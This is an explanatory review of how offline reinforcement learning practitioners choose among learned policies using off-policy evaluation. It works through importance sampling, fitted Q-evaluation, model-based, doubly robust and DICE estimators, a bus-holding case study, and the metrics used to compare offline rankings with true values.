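# Choosing among learned policies with off-policy evaluation: how well offline rankings track true value

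## The problem of choosing a policy from logged data

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that trains programs to make sequences of decisions. A program takes an action, the situation changes, and a number called the reward measures how well things went. Over many such rounds, a training algorithm adjusts the program to increase the total reward. The algorithm usually learns by trial and error, but in offline reinforcement learning it learns only from a fixed log of decisions that someone or something else made. This approach appeals to people working in medicine, transport and robotics, where a half-trained program can do serious damage.

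Engineers who train policies from logged data usually end up with dozens or hundreds of them, because each algorithm and hyperparameter setting produces a different policy. They can deploy only one, and they would like to choose it before running any of them.

### A bus route

Shen, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, study buses that leave the terminus at equal intervals but arrive downstream in clumps. A late bus finds more people waiting at each stop and falls further behind, while the bus after it finds fewer and catches up. The usual remedy is holding, in which a driver who gets too close to the bus in front waits a little before leaving a stop. How long to wait must be decided each time a bus is ready to depart. The study covers the morning peak on Route 34 in Chengdu, a loop of 43 stops.

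The field's standard terms fit this case fairly well. The **state** is what the decision-maker can observe when deciding, here the distances to the buses ahead and behind, and which stop it is. The **action** is the holding time, from zero up to a maximum set by the operator. The **reward** comes when the bus leaves the following stop. It is higher when the buses are more evenly spaced, with a small penalty for holding. An **episode** is one complete run of the process, here the two hours from 7:30 to 9:30, and the **horizon** is the number of decisions in it. **Discounting** gives later rewards less weight. Shen and colleagues use a discount factor of 0.9, so a reward one decision later counts for 0.9 of its full value and a reward ten decisions later for about 0.35.

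A **policy** is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. "Wait thirty seconds whenever the bus ahead is less than 400 metres away" is a policy, and so is a neural network that turns the two distances and the stop into a holding time. The **true value** of a policy π is the total reward it can be expected to earn when it is actually run:

J(π) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

Here r₀, r₁ and so on are the successive rewards, γ is the discount factor, and E is the average over everything left to chance, such as traffic, passengers and any randomness in the policy. Some authors leave out γ and add up the rewards to the end of the episode.

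The **behaviour policy** is the policy that generated the log. On Route 34, it was the simplest possible policy, which was never to hold a bus. The **candidate policies** are the finite set of learned policies to choose from. An operator would not know their true values, but Shen and colleagues did because their logs came from a simulator fitted to GPS records of the route, and they could afterwards run each candidate in it for a hundred episodes.

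### From training to deployment

*Hyperparameter Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Paine, Paduraru and colleagues, 2020) sets out the workflow that the bus study follows, which has changed little since. The version below lists ranking as a separate step.

1. Train many policies on the log, using different algorithms and different hyperparameters. A hyperparameter is a setting that someone fixes before training starts, such as the size of the neural network or the number of training steps. Each run yields one candidate.
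2. Compute for each candidate a single number, its **validation score**, from logged data only. Most scores are estimates of true value, which analysts obtain by reweighting the logged episodes, by fitting a function that predicts future reward, or by running the candidate in a simulator learned from the log.
3. Rank the candidates by score.
4. Deploy the top scorer, or run the top k for a while and keep whichever does best.

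Studies differ in how far they separate training from scoring. Tang and Wiens (2021), in *Model Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, split the log in two, train on one part and score on the other, so that a policy cannot do well by memorising the test episodes. Paine and colleagues let training and scoring use the same data, and the bus study takes its scores directly from the last round of training.

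A larger difference lies in whether the last step includes live testing. If the top-scoring policy goes straight into service, the choice rests on the log alone. *A Clean Slate for Offline RL* (Jackson, Berdica and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes this from testing several candidates live before choosing one, and distinguishes both from switching between policies once the system is in service. Shen and colleagues suggest that a bus company might run its shortlisted policies on different days and then keep the best. In *Active Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the candidates are pretrained offline with different hyperparameters and continue learning from live data, and a limited budget of further training must be divided among them. The final choice depends less on the offline ranking as the amount of live running increases.

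### Why held-out data are not enough

Choosing a policy from logged data is harder than choosing a classifier. To choose among ten programs that sort photographs into cats and dogs, one can set aside a thousand labelled photographs, run each program on them and count the mistakes. This works because the label on a photograph does not depend on the program's answer, so the same labels can be used to test any other cat-and-dog classifier.

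A log of decisions contains no such labels. Suppose a bus left the twelfth stop at 8:05, close behind the one in front, without waiting. The log contains the spacing that followed. A candidate policy would have kept that bus at the stop for forty seconds, but the data don't show what would have happened then, however many episodes the analyst set aside. As Tang and Wiens put it, the task requires estimating counterfactuals. Averaging the rewards in the held-out episodes gives the value of the behaviour policy, which is the same number for every candidate.

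The problem grows over an episode because each decision affects the states that follow. If the bus had waited, its distance from neighbouring buses at the thirteenth stop would have been different, so the next decision would have started from a different state. If a candidate policy agrees with the log on nine decisions out of ten, and the disagreements are independent, only about 12 per cent of twenty-decision episodes and about 0.5 per cent of fifty-decision episodes contain no disagreement.

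### Coverage and distribution shift

How serious this problem is depends on **coverage**, the degree to which the logged data contain the states and actions that a candidate would produce. *A Tutorial* (Che, 2025) gives the usual formal definition. For each state-action pair at each step, the probability that the policy reaches the pair is divided by the pair's probability in the data. Coverage holds if the largest of these ratios is below some constant C. If a candidate chooses a hold of about forty seconds at close spacing in 5 per cent of its decisions, and such holds make up 0.05 per cent of the log, the ratio is 100. Ten thousand logged decisions would then include about five such holds, whereas the candidate would make about five hundred. If the log contains none, the ratio is infinite, and any score for that candidate relies on extrapolation.

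Logged data can be required to cover every conceivable policy or only a particular one. Covering every policy is demanding. Che gives the example of Go, where some policy can reach almost any position, so a dataset spread evenly over all positions would have to be enormous. Choosing from a finite set of policies falls between the two, since the log must cover every candidate. Covering only the good candidates is not enough, because a bad one with an unreliable score may rank first.

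**Distribution shift** is the mismatch between the states and actions in the log and those that a candidate policy would generate. Fu, Norouzi and colleagues (2021) deliberately built it into the test suite in *Benchmarks for Deep Off-Policy Evaluation*. In one half of the suite, the logs came from the whole training history of earlier agents, and the candidates learned from those same logs, which keeps the mismatch small. In the other half, the logs came from sources such as human demonstrations and random exploration, while most of the candidates had learned separately by trial and error. Fu and colleagues regard the second arrangement as closer to practice.

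The bus log is an extreme case because it contains no holding at all. By the ratio above, it fails to cover any candidate that ever holds a bus. Shen and colleagues get round this by relabelling each unusually long journey between stops as a hold of corresponding length, since a bus that meets heavy traffic reaches the next stop late, much as if the driver had waited before setting off. However, a delayed bus is not quite the same as a held one, and an unusually quick journey cannot be entered as a negative hold. Under some assumptions about the route, they prove an upper limit on the resulting mismatch, which depends on how much journey times vary. More variable traffic therefore provides a wider range of relabelled holds but makes the relabelling less accurate.

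Shen and colleagues also trained policies on a second log, from buses run under a sensible rule-based holding policy. These policies did worse than those trained on the unheld buses, and worse than the rule that had produced the log. The researchers think it plausible that the rule left a narrower range of states and actions to learn from, because it always did much the same thing in the same situation. If they are right, a log from a competent behaviour policy can have poor coverage.

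### Estimating values and choosing policies

**Off-policy evaluation** (OPE) means estimating a policy's true value from data logged under a different policy. **Offline policy selection** (OPS) means choosing one or a few policies from a candidate set using only logged data. *When is Offline Policy Selection Sample Efficient for Reinforcement Learning?* (Liu, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2026) defines success for each task. An OPE method succeeds if, with high probability, its estimate is within ε of the policy's true value. An OPS method succeeds if, with high probability, the policy it returns has a true value within ε of the best candidate's, whether or not the method estimates any values accurately.

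A scoring method can estimate the values of policies poorly and still pick the best one. Suppose three candidates have true values of 10, 12 and 15, and a method scores them 4, 6 and 9. Every score is too low by 6, but the order is right, so the method picks the third policy, which is the best. Now suppose another method scores them 10, 14 and 13. Its average absolute error is only 1.3, less than a quarter of the first method's, but it picks the second policy, which is worth 3 less than the best. An error shared by all the candidates doesn't change their order, so a wrong choice comes from errors that differ between candidates.

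For this reason, studies of selection judge scores mainly by rank correlation, which measures how well the order of the scores matches the order of the true values, and by regret, the value lost by choosing according to the scores. Liu, Nagarajan and colleagues point out that selection is trivial when all the candidates have the same true value, since any choice is correct, but estimating that value may still be very hard.

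Nearly all the scores on Route 34 were too low, probably, according to Shen and colleagues, because a log of unheld buses consists largely of bad spacing. The scores still ranked the policies reasonably well, with a rank correlation of 0.67 (1 is perfect agreement). The best candidate kept the standard deviation of the intervals between buses to 96 seconds, with an average hold of 28 seconds. It was not among the five highest scorers, but one of those five achieved 98 seconds with the same average hold, and the other four were between 111 and 125. A company that tested all five would therefore have lost very little. However, the candidates fell into two groups, one of which had learned nothing useful, and a score that only told the groups apart would already produce a respectable correlation. The correlation is therefore weaker evidence about the order among the good policies, from which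 the final choice is made.

### Why the choice matters, and how it gets avoided

Careful selection matters because candidate policies differ widely in quality. Paine and colleagues trained 256 policies for each of their simulated tasks, using three algorithms and a modest grid of settings (two network widths, two depths, two learning rates and so on). The results varied enough for them to conclude that offline algorithms are not robust to these choices. Fu and colleagues saw large differences between algorithms, and between snapshots of one algorithm at different points in its training. Nor can one simply pick a good algorithm in advance. When Jackson and colleagues compared ten algorithms on nine datasets, none did well on all of them, and the two strongest overall each did worse than weaker algorithms on some.

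A wide spread in the policies' true values means that choosing well can improve the result, but it doesn't show that choosing by a given score will do so. The simplest baseline is random selection. Kurenkov and Kolesnikov (2021), in *Showing Your Offline Reinforcement Learning Work*, found it competitive with the selection methods they tried.

Much of the research literature does not select policies offline. Researchers train policies under many settings, run them in the simulated environment, and report the setting that did best. Liu, Nagarajan and colleagues cite conservative Q-learning, a widely used offline algorithm, as an example. Its developers started from online algorithms already tuned to the same environments, then chose the step size by running the learned policies. Jackson and colleagues add that papers seldom disclose how much of this testing took place, so a better result may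 reflect a better algorithm or only a longer search. The bus study also relies on the simulator for tuning in its main comparisons, as Shen and colleagues acknowledge. Their offline method uses settings found for its online counterpart by a grid search in the simulator, and they tuned its one additional setting there too. They choose from logged data only in a later part of the paper.

Running every candidate policy to see which performs best is a defensible way to find out what an algorithm can do at its best. It is little help for deployment, because anyone who can run every candidate until its value is clear doesn't need a validation score. A hospital can't try dozens of treatment policies on patients to see which is best. Tang and Wiens report that most studies of reinforcement learning on health records have instead fixed their hyperparameters in advance, which avoids live trials but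 doesn't ensure that the resulting policy is the best available. *Model Selection for Off-policy Evaluation* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) still describes validation on held-out data as an open problem that has held back practical use. It also notes that many of the methods that produce validation scores have hyperparameters of their own, which also have to be chosen from the log.

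## How validation scores are computed

A small example shows how the main validation scores work and where each can go wrong. Each episode is a single decision between action L, which earns a reward of 1, and action R, which earns 2. The behaviour policy chose L with probability 0.9 and R with 0.1, and the log holds ten episodes. The candidate policies are "always L" and "always R", with true values of 1 and 2, so a good score should rank "always R" first.

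### Importance sampling

Importance sampling (IS) gives more weight to episodes that the candidate would have been more likely to produce. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, defines the weight as the probability of the whole episode under the candidate divided by its probability under the behaviour policy. Both probabilities include the chances of moving from each state to the next, but those depend only on the environment and cancel. What remains is a product of action probabilities, where π is the candidate and b the behaviour policy:

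w = [π(a₀|s₀) / b(a₀|s₀)] × [π(a₁|s₁) / b(a₁|s₁)] × …

Plain IS multiplies each episode's total reward G by its weight and averages over the n episodes:

score = (1/n) Σ wᵢGᵢ

For "always R", an R episode has weight 1/0.1 = 10 and an L episode has weight 0. For "always L", an L episode has weight 1/0.9, or about 1.11. The scores therefore depend only on how many times R appears in the ten episodes.

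| R episodes in the log | Probability | Plain IS, "always L" | Plain IS, "always R" | Weighted IS, "always R" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35% | 1.11 | 0 | undefined |
| 1 | 39% | 1.00 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 19% | 0.89 | 4 | 2 |
| 3 or more | 7% | 0.78 or less | 6 or more | 2 |

Plain IS is unbiased, since the score of "always R" averages exactly 2 over all possible logs. But it picks the worse policy whenever R never appears in the log, which has probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent. "Always R" scores zero in those logs and far too high in logs with several R episodes. These errors balance out in the average, but that doesn't help an analyst whose log has no R. Doroudi, Thomas and Brunskill use a similar task in *Importance Sampling for Fair Policy Selection* (2018), with a single logged episode, and there IS picks the worse policy 90 per cent of the time. They add that making the better action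 rarer in the log widens the gap between the two policies and makes the right choice less likely.

**Weighted IS** divides by the sum of the weights instead of by n:

score = Σ wᵢGᵢ / Σ wᵢ

In this task the score is exact for any action that appears in the log. If R never appears, the score of "always R" is zero divided by zero, and the ranking depends on how the software handles that. Fu and colleagues, for example, add a little noise to deterministic candidates so that their action probabilities are never zero. If "always R" becomes "R with probability 0.99", every episode in an all-L log has the same tiny weight, the weights cancel, and the score is 1. "Always L" with the same noise also scores 1, so the analyst gets a tie instead of a wrong answer.

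Both versions need the behaviour policy's probabilities, but many logs do not record them, so evaluators usually estimate them from the log. Hanna, Niekum and Stone (2018), in *Importance Sampling Policy Evaluation with an Estimated Behavior Policy*, found that probabilities estimated from the same data often give lower error than the true ones. In the small task, if two of the ten episodes are R, the estimated probability of R is 0.2, each R episode has weight 5, and plain IS scores "always R" at exactly 2 instead of 4. The score changes because the estimated probabilities correct for R having come up, by chance, more often than expected.

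### Importance sampling over many decisions

Suppose each episode now consists of H such decisions, and the behaviour policy chooses independently each time. For "always R", plain IS gives an episode a non-zero weight only if all H actions were R. This happens with probability 0.1ᴴ, and the weight is then 10ᴴ. With five decisions, only one episode in 100,000 on average gets a non-zero weight. A log of 10,000 episodes contains no such episode about 90 per cent of the time, and the score for "always R" is then zero. If the log contains one, the score is 100, ten times the true value. Reducing the typical error to a tenth of the true value would take about ten million episodes. *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang and Li, 2015) notes that the variance of IS easily grows exponentially with the horizon.

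**Per-decision IS** weights each reward only by the actions up to that point:

score = (1/n) Σᵢ Σₜ γᵗ wᵢ,₀:ₜ rᵢ,ₜ

Here wᵢ,₀:ₜ is the product of the ratios in episode i from the first decision to decision t. Later ratios are left out because a reward can't depend on actions taken after it, so they would add only noise. In a log of 1,000 five-decision episodes, about 100 begin with R, ten with two Rs and one with three. Such a log gives a fair estimate of the first two rewards, a very rough one of the third, and usually none of the last two. About 37 per cent of such logs contain no episode that begins with three Rs. In those logs, "always R" tends to score about 4, below the 5 or so for "always L". This method goes wrong far less often than plain IS, which would do so on 99 per cent of all logs of this size.

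Weighted IS is of little use here unless the candidate has some randomness. If the candidate chooses R with probability 0.99, each R multiplies an episode's weight by 9.9 and each L by 0.011, so replacing one L with an R makes an episode count about 890 times as much. A typical log of 1,000 episodes has about eight with three Rs and none with more. Those eight carry about 99 per cent of the weight, and the score is their average total reward of 8. The true value is nearly 10, so the score is too low, but the order is right.

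A few episodes therefore decide the score, and this is how importance sampling typically misranks candidates. If high rewards come only in episodes that the behaviour policy seldom produces, most logs will miss them. In the longer 2017 version of their paper, Doroudi and colleagues construct a chain of ten states. Going right earns nothing until the end of the chain, where it earns 10 each time, while going left earns 1 and returns to the start. The behaviour policy chooses at random. One candidate goes left 99 per cent of the time and the other goes right 99 per cent of the time. Their weights have the same distribution, but the second earns far more. With 1,000 episodes of 200 steps, plain IS ranks the worse policy higher about 60 per cent of the time, and weighted IS does so about 95 per cent of the time. They remark that a person looking briefly at the data would see the pattern.

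Episodes of different lengths cause a related error. In another example from the same paper, half the episodes last two steps and half last 80, and the better candidate earns its reward in the long ones. Its true value is about 40, against 1.4 for the other candidate, but the median plain IS scores are 0.01 and 0.98. The ranking is reversed because a product of 80 ratios is almost always tiny. Students who abandon a tutoring program early produce short episodes, so this bias could favour a program that makes them quit.

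The error of plain IS depends on the size of each departure from the behaviour policy as well as the number of decisions, and many small departures do less harm than a few large ones. *Empirical Study of Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (Voloshin, Le and colleagues, 2019) compares two cases in which the largest possible weight is about the same. In the first, the candidate takes an action with probability 0.125 where the behaviour policy used 0.1, over 100 decisions. In the second, the candidate uses 0.9 instead of 0.1, over ten decisions. The relative squared error of plain IS was 0.017 in the first case and 1.0 in the second. The average squared weight explains the gap, since it is about 2 in the first case and over a billion in the second.

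Some analysts cap the weights, which reduces the variance but introduces bias. Others rank candidates by a cautious bound on their value instead of by the estimate. In *Logarithmic Smoothing for Pessimistic Off-Policy Evaluation, Selection and Learning* (2024), plain and weighted IS sometimes chose policies worse than the behaviour policy when the log was small, while selection by such bounds avoided very poor choices. But if the log contains no R, a cautious bound would only strengthen the lead of "always L" over "always R".

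### Fitted Q-evaluation

Another method predicts rewards instead of weighting them. For the one-step task, a reward model estimates each action's average reward from the log and scores each candidate by the estimate for its action. If R appears even once, the model gives 1 for L and 2 for R, as weighted IS does. If R never appears, its predicted reward depends on the type of model. A lookup table that starts at zero ranks "always L" first, a model that gives every action the overall average produces a tie, and a neural network could predict almost any value for R.

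Fitted Q-evaluation (FQE) extends this to many decisions. It learns the Q-function of a fixed candidate policy, which is the expected future reward after each action if the candidate makes all later decisions. *Batch Policy Learning under Constraints* (Le, Voloshin and Yue, 2019) introduced FQE using costs, but the steps below use rewards.

1. Start with an arbitrary Q-function, Q₀.
2. For each logged transition, consisting of a state s, an action a, a reward r and a next state s′, compute the target y = r + γQₖ₋₁(s′, π(s′)). The next state comes from the log, but the next action is the candidate's.
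3. Fit a new function Qₖ by ordinary regression, predicting y from s and a.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for a chosen number of rounds, K.
5. Average Q_K(s₀, π(s₀)) over the initial states in the log. This average Q-value is the candidate's score.

If the candidate is stochastic, steps 2 and 5 average over its possible actions. Fitted Q-iteration, an older algorithm for training policies, uses the best next action in step 2 instead of the candidate's. With neural networks, continuous training usually replaces the separate rounds. As *State-Action Similarity-Based Representations for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2023) describes, training continuously adjusts one network to reduce the squared difference between its predictions and the targets, which come from a second copy that is updated only occasionally.

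Suppose the state in the five-decision task is the decision number, there is no discounting, and Q₀ is zero. The first round of FQE estimates a reward of 1 for L and 2 for R at every decision. The second round adds the candidate's reward at the following decision, and after five rounds "always R" has the correct score of 10. This only requires R to appear in the log at least once at each of the five decisions, perhaps in five different episodes. A log of 50 episodes meets this condition about 97 per cent of the time. Plain IS needs an episode in which every action was R, which occurs about once in 100,000 episodes.

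FQE can go wrong in step 2 because the candidate's action at the next state may never appear there in the log, leaving no data to correct the prediction. Suppose the actions are doses, with L as dose 1 and R as dose 2, and add a dose 3 that earns nothing and never appears in the log. A straight line through the logged rewards predicts a reward of 3 for dose 3. When FQE evaluates "always dose 3", each round adds another 3, so the score after five rounds is 15. FQE therefore ranks this policy first, ahead of "always R", although its true value is 0 and that of "always R" is 10.

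When FQE misranks policies, it typically overrates those that choose actions the log covers poorly. Training pushes a policy towards actions with high predicted rewards, so the poorly covered actions it chooses are likely to be ones whose predictions are too high. FQE then fits a similar function to the same log, or one much like it, and tends to repeat the error. If policies were drawn at random, some scores would be too high and others too low. Fu and colleagues saw this overrating on their benchmark, where one version of FQE severely overestimated the values of poor policies on the tasks where it performed worst. *Continuous Doubly Constrained Batch Reinforcement Learning* (2021) calls the problem "wild extrapolation" and adds a penalty on overestimation, which improved the estimates' correlation with true returns in most of its tasks.

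### Model-based evaluation

Model-based evaluation runs the candidate policy in a simulator learned from the logged data. The simulator has one function that predicts the next state from the current state and action, another that predicts the reward and, if episodes vary in length, a third that predicts when they end. Each run starts from a logged initial state, and the candidate's average total reward across runs is its score. Fu and colleagues used neural networks that give a probability distribution over the next state and reward, trained to make the logged outcomes as likely as possible.

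Jiang and Li observe that estimating a policy's value with a simulator learned from the log works well when there are few states and the log contains each state-action pair often enough. With many states, the simulator must generalise, and it may be unable to represent the real system however much data there is. The resulting bias is hard to measure from the log. Generalisation is also a plausible explanation for the typical ranking failure, in which the simulator gives all the candidates similar values. Fu and colleagues found this pattern on the tasks where one of their learned models ranked policies worst.

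The one-step task shows how this can happen. A model with limited data on an action tends to pull its prediction towards the overall average to avoid overfitting. Suppose one of the ten logged episodes is R, so the average reward is 1.1, and suppose the model in effect adds nine observations at that average to each action's data. It then predicts 1.05 for L and 1.19 for R. The order is still right, but the gap has shrunk from 1 to 0.14, and small errors elsewhere can reverse the order. In the extreme case, the model's predictions don't depend on the action, and both candidates score 1.1. Such a model can still predict most logged outcomes well because the log is mostly L, so a good fit to the log is poor evidence that a simulator can distinguish the candidates.

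### Doubly robust estimates

IS suffers mainly from variance and fitted models mainly from bias, so it is natural to combine them. A doubly robust (DR) estimate starts from a model's prediction and uses importance weights to correct the model's errors on the logged actions. For one decision:

score = V̂ + (1/n) Σ wᵢ(rᵢ − R̂(aᵢ))

Here R̂ is the predicted reward of an action and V̂ is the prediction for the candidate. If a model fitted to other data predicts 1.5 for R, DR scores "always R" at 1.5, 2 or 2.5 when the ten episodes contain zero, one or two Rs. The plain IS scores are 0, 2 and 4. Both methods average 2 over all possible logs, but DR varies much less, and here it ranks "always R" first even when R is missing. In that case the correction is zero and the score is just the model's prediction, so DR would have picked the wrong policy if the model had predicted 0.5.

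Jiang and Li extend the formula to many decisions by working backwards from the end of each episode:

DRₜ = V̂(sₜ) + ρₜ(rₜ + γDRₜ₊₁ − Q̂(sₜ, aₜ))

Here ρₜ is the ratio of action probabilities at decision t, and Q̂ and V̂ are estimates, for example from FQE or a learned simulator. If Q̂ is zero everywhere, the formula becomes per-decision IS. If Q̂ is exactly right in the five-decision task, every correction is zero and "always R" scores 10 on any log. If rewards or state changes are random, the variance may be large even when Q̂ is perfect.

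DR misranks candidates when large weights multiply errors in the model. If the model predicts 1.5 for R at every decision, an all-R episode contributes a correction of 0.5 × 10⁵, or 50,000, at the fifth decision alone. Weighted DR normalises the weights to limit this. Another version, MAGIC, uses DR for the first part of an episode and the model for the rest, and searches for the best mixture of switching points. Doroudi and colleagues point out that such combinations can still choose the worse policy more often than not, because each of the estimators they combine can do so.

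Importance sampling (IS) and doubly robust (DR) estimates are guaranteed to be unbiased only if the candidate policy is independent of the episodes used to compute the score. For DR, the model must be independent of those episodes too. An analyst who scores policies on the log they were trained on loses this guarantee.

### Occupancy ratios

Importance sampling fails over long horizons because it weights whole sequences of actions. The DICE family of methods (the name stands for distribution correction estimation) instead weights each state-action pair by how often the candidate would visit it, compared with how often it appears in the log. The visiting frequency, or occupancy, is

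d(s, a) = (1 − γ) Σₜ γᵗ Pr(sₜ = s, aₜ = a)

and the weight ζ(s, a) is the candidate's occupancy divided by the pair's frequency in the log. Averaging ζ × r over all logged transitions and dividing by 1 − γ gives the candidate's value. van der Laan, Syrgkanis and Kallus (2026), in *Model Selection for Off-Policy Evaluation via Bellman Tournaments*, treat this ratio and the Q-function as the two central objects in evaluation over an infinite horizon, since either is enough to give the policy's value.

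In the five-decision task without discounting, occupancy is the share of all decisions. "Always R" chooses R at every decision and the behaviour policy chooses it a tenth of the time, so the ratio for R is 10 at every decision and does not grow with H. Ten episodes contain 50 decisions, about five of them R. If the analyst knew the ratios exactly, the score of "always R" would be twice the number of Rs, or 10 on average, and would fall below the score of "always L" on about 11 per cent of logs. Plain IS on the same ten episodes would almost always score "always R" at zero.

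In practice the ratios are unknown, and a method has to learn them without running the candidate. *DualDICE* (Nachum, Chow and colleagues, 2019) uses the fact that ½mx² − nx is smallest at x = n/m. If m is a state-action pair's frequency in the log and n is its occupancy under the candidate, the best x is the ratio. Summed over all pairs, the first term is an average over the log, but the second is an average over the candidate's visits, which are not available. *DualDICE* therefore writes x(s, a) as ν(s, a) minus the discounted average of ν at the next state and the candidate's next action. When the second term is summed over an episode, everything cancels except ν at the start, which the analyst can compute from initial states. The method needs neither the behaviour policy's probabilities nor complete episodes.

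The first term is still hard to estimate because it squares an average over next states, and the log usually contains only one next state for each visit. Nachum and colleagues avoid this difficulty by introducing a second function, ζ, and finding a pair of functions where one minimises an expression and the other maximises it. *Off-Policy Evaluation via the Regularized Lagrangian* (Yang, Nachum and colleagues, 2020) shows that several DICE methods are versions of one such problem. Its solution contains both a Q-function and the ratios, so one can estimate the policy's value from the Q-function at the initial states, the reweighted rewards, or a combination of the two.

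Ordinary gradient methods may not converge on these problems, especially with neural networks. Adding penalty terms makes them more stable but can bias the estimate, depending on which term is penalised and how the analyst calculates the value. According to Yang and colleagues, penalising the ratios biases the value calculated from the Q-function but not, with enough data and flexible functions, the value calculated from reweighted rewards.

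A DICE ranking can go wrong because the optimisation runs separately for each candidate and may end with a different error each time. It can also go wrong if the learned ratios are too smooth. If they were all 1, every candidate would get the same score, the average logged reward. The method also depends on coverage, since there is no reward to reweight if R never appears in the logged data.

### Scores left over from training

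Many offline algorithms train a Q-function, known as the critic, alongside the policy. The validation score that takes the least computation is the critic's average value at the initial states, which requires no further training and is computed the same way as in the last step of FQE. Paine and colleagues also trained a critic for policies that only imitate the log, solely to score them.

Like FQE, the critic tends to overrate policies that choose actions outside the data, usually by more than FQE does. If the critic in the dose example predicts 3 for the untested dose, training produces a policy that chooses that dose, and the same prediction then gives the policy a high score. Across many training runs, those whose critics overestimate most will tend to rank first. FQE learns a new Q-function after the policy is fixed, so some of the original errors may not recur. In Paine and colleagues'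 experiments, FQE greatly reduced overestimation but did not remove it, and both scores most overrated the policies trained purely to maximise the critic.

**Temporal-difference error** is the average over the log of r + γQ(s′, π(s′)) − Q(s, a), or of that quantity squared. It measures how far the critic's value for a state and action differs from the reward plus the critic's discounted value for what came next. Paine and colleagues suggest that it reflects the critic's quality more than the policy's. In the one-step task, the correct Q-function gives an error of zero for both candidates, although one is worth twice as much as the other. Van der Laan and colleagues explain that when transitions are random, even a correct Q-function has a positive squared error, whose size depends on the Q-function itself.

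**Off-policy classification**, which Irpan and colleagues proposed in 2019, tests whether the critic gives higher values to actions from successful episodes. In the "soft" version that Paine and colleagues use, the score is the average Q-value over state-action pairs in successful episodes, minus the average over all logged pairs. The analyst has to set the total reward that counts as success. If success in the one-step task means a reward above 1.5 and one of the ten episodes is R, the score is 2 − 1.1 = 0.9 for both candidates. They tie because the score uses only the logged actions, not the action each candidate would choose. In longer tasks the candidate's later decisions affect the Q-values, so ties are less likely. However, multiplying all of a critic's values by ten would also multiply its score by ten. Paine and colleagues also suggest that a good policy may behave very differently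 from the log in the states of unsuccessful episodes, where the critic's values may be too inaccurate for a meaningful comparison.

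## How agreement between rankings and true values is measured

Researchers who study policy selection mostly work in simulators, where they can run every candidate policy and compare the ranking by offline score with the ranking by true value. They summarise the comparison with several measures, and the best scoring method can depend on the measure used.

Take six candidate policies, A to F, with true values of 100, 60, 50, 40, 30 and 20. Three scoring methods rank them as follows:

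- top swap: B, A, C, D, E, F
- bottom swap: A, B, C, D, F, E
- reversed tail: A, F, E, D, C, B

### Error and order

**Absolute error** is the distance between a candidate's score Ĵ and its true value J, usually averaged over the n candidates:

mean absolute error = (1/n) Σ |Ĵᵢ − Jᵢ|

The size of the error in a value estimate matters to someone who needs to know how much a policy will earn, for instance to decide whether to deploy it at all. *Beyond IPS* (2026), a study of advertising systems, expresses each error as a percentage of the policy's true value. The size of the error matters less for selection, so Tang and Wiens leave out squared error. Paine and colleagues still report absolute error, partly because zero error would guarantee a perfect ranking.

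**Spearman's correlation** measures how well the whole order matches. If dᵢ is the difference between candidate i's place by score and its place by true value, and there are no ties, then

ρ = 1 − 6Σdᵢ² / [n(n² − 1)]

In the top swap, A and B are each one place out, so Σdᵢ² is 2 and ρ is 1 − 12/210, or 0.94. *HOPE* (2023) gives the general definition, which is the ordinary (Pearson) correlation between the two sets of ranks. *Hybrid Value Estimation for Off-policy Evaluation and Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) prints the formula with the values themselves in place of the ranks, which makes it Pearson's correlation between scores and values. One exceptional policy can dominate that correlation. For example, if the reversed tail comes from scores of 100 for A and 20, 30, 40, 50 and 60 for B to F, Pearson's correlation is 0.5 but Spearman's is −0.14.

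**Kendall's correlation** counts pairs. If C pairs of candidates are in the right order and D pairs are in the wrong order,

τ = (C − D) / [n(n − 1)/2]

Swapping the top two policies leaves 14 of the 15 pairs in the right order, so Kendall's τ is 13/15, or 0.87. (1 + τ)/2 is the chance that the scores put a randomly drawn pair in the right order, which is useful to someone who often has to choose between two policies.

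Neither correlation accounts for how far apart the true values are. Swapping E and F at the bottom gives the same ρ and τ as swapping A and B at the top, but for an operator who deploys the top scorer, only the top swap reduces the true value of the deployed policy, by 40.

### The value of the choice

**Regret@k** is the value lost if an operator runs the k highest scorers, learns their true values and keeps the best:

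regret@k = (best true value among all candidates) − (best true value among the k highest scorers)

Regret@1 is the loss from deploying the top scorer directly. The top swap has a regret@1 of 40 and a regret@2 of zero, because A is one of its two highest scorers.

**Normalised regret** divides this loss by the gap between the best and worst candidates, so that researchers can average it over tasks with different reward scales. It is 0 for the best possible choice and 1 for the worst. The top swap's normalised regret@1 is 40/80, or 0.5. *Supervised Off-Policy Ranking* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) uses this formula. *Showing Your Offline Reinforcement Learning Work* (Kurenkov and Kolesnikov) reports one minus this quantity, so higher numbers are better in that paper.

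Regret is hard to interpret without a baseline. Choosing one of the six policies at random gives an average normalised regret of 0.63, so the top swap's 0.5 is only slightly better than chance. Testing two at random gives 0.42, and testing all six always gives zero. Paine and colleagues plot the regret of the policy with the median true value alongside their results as a baseline.

**Top-k precision** is the share of the k truly best policies that appear among the k highest-scoring ones. It suits a team that wants several good policies, perhaps to train them further. *Offline Policy Selection under Uncertainty* (Yang, Dai and colleagues, 2020) defines it along with top-k accuracy, a stricter version that also requires each policy to be in its exact position. With k = 3, the top swap has a precision of 1 and the reversed tail has a precision of 1/3, but both have an accuracy of 1/3.

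The **rate of picking the best policy** is the share of repeated trials, each with a new log or a new set of trained policies, in which the highest-scoring candidate is truly the best. Any other choice counts as a failure, whether the chosen policy is slightly worse than the best or much worse. *Active Offline Policy Selection* (2021) also reports the true rank of the chosen policy, which at least distinguishes choosing the second-best policy from choosing the worst.

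| Measure | Top swap | Bottom swap | Reversed tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spearman's correlation | 0.94 | 0.94 | −0.14 |
| Kendall's correlation | 0.87 | 0.87 | −0.33 |
| Normalised regret@1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Normalised regret@2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Top-3 precision | 1 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Picks the best policy | no | yes | yes |

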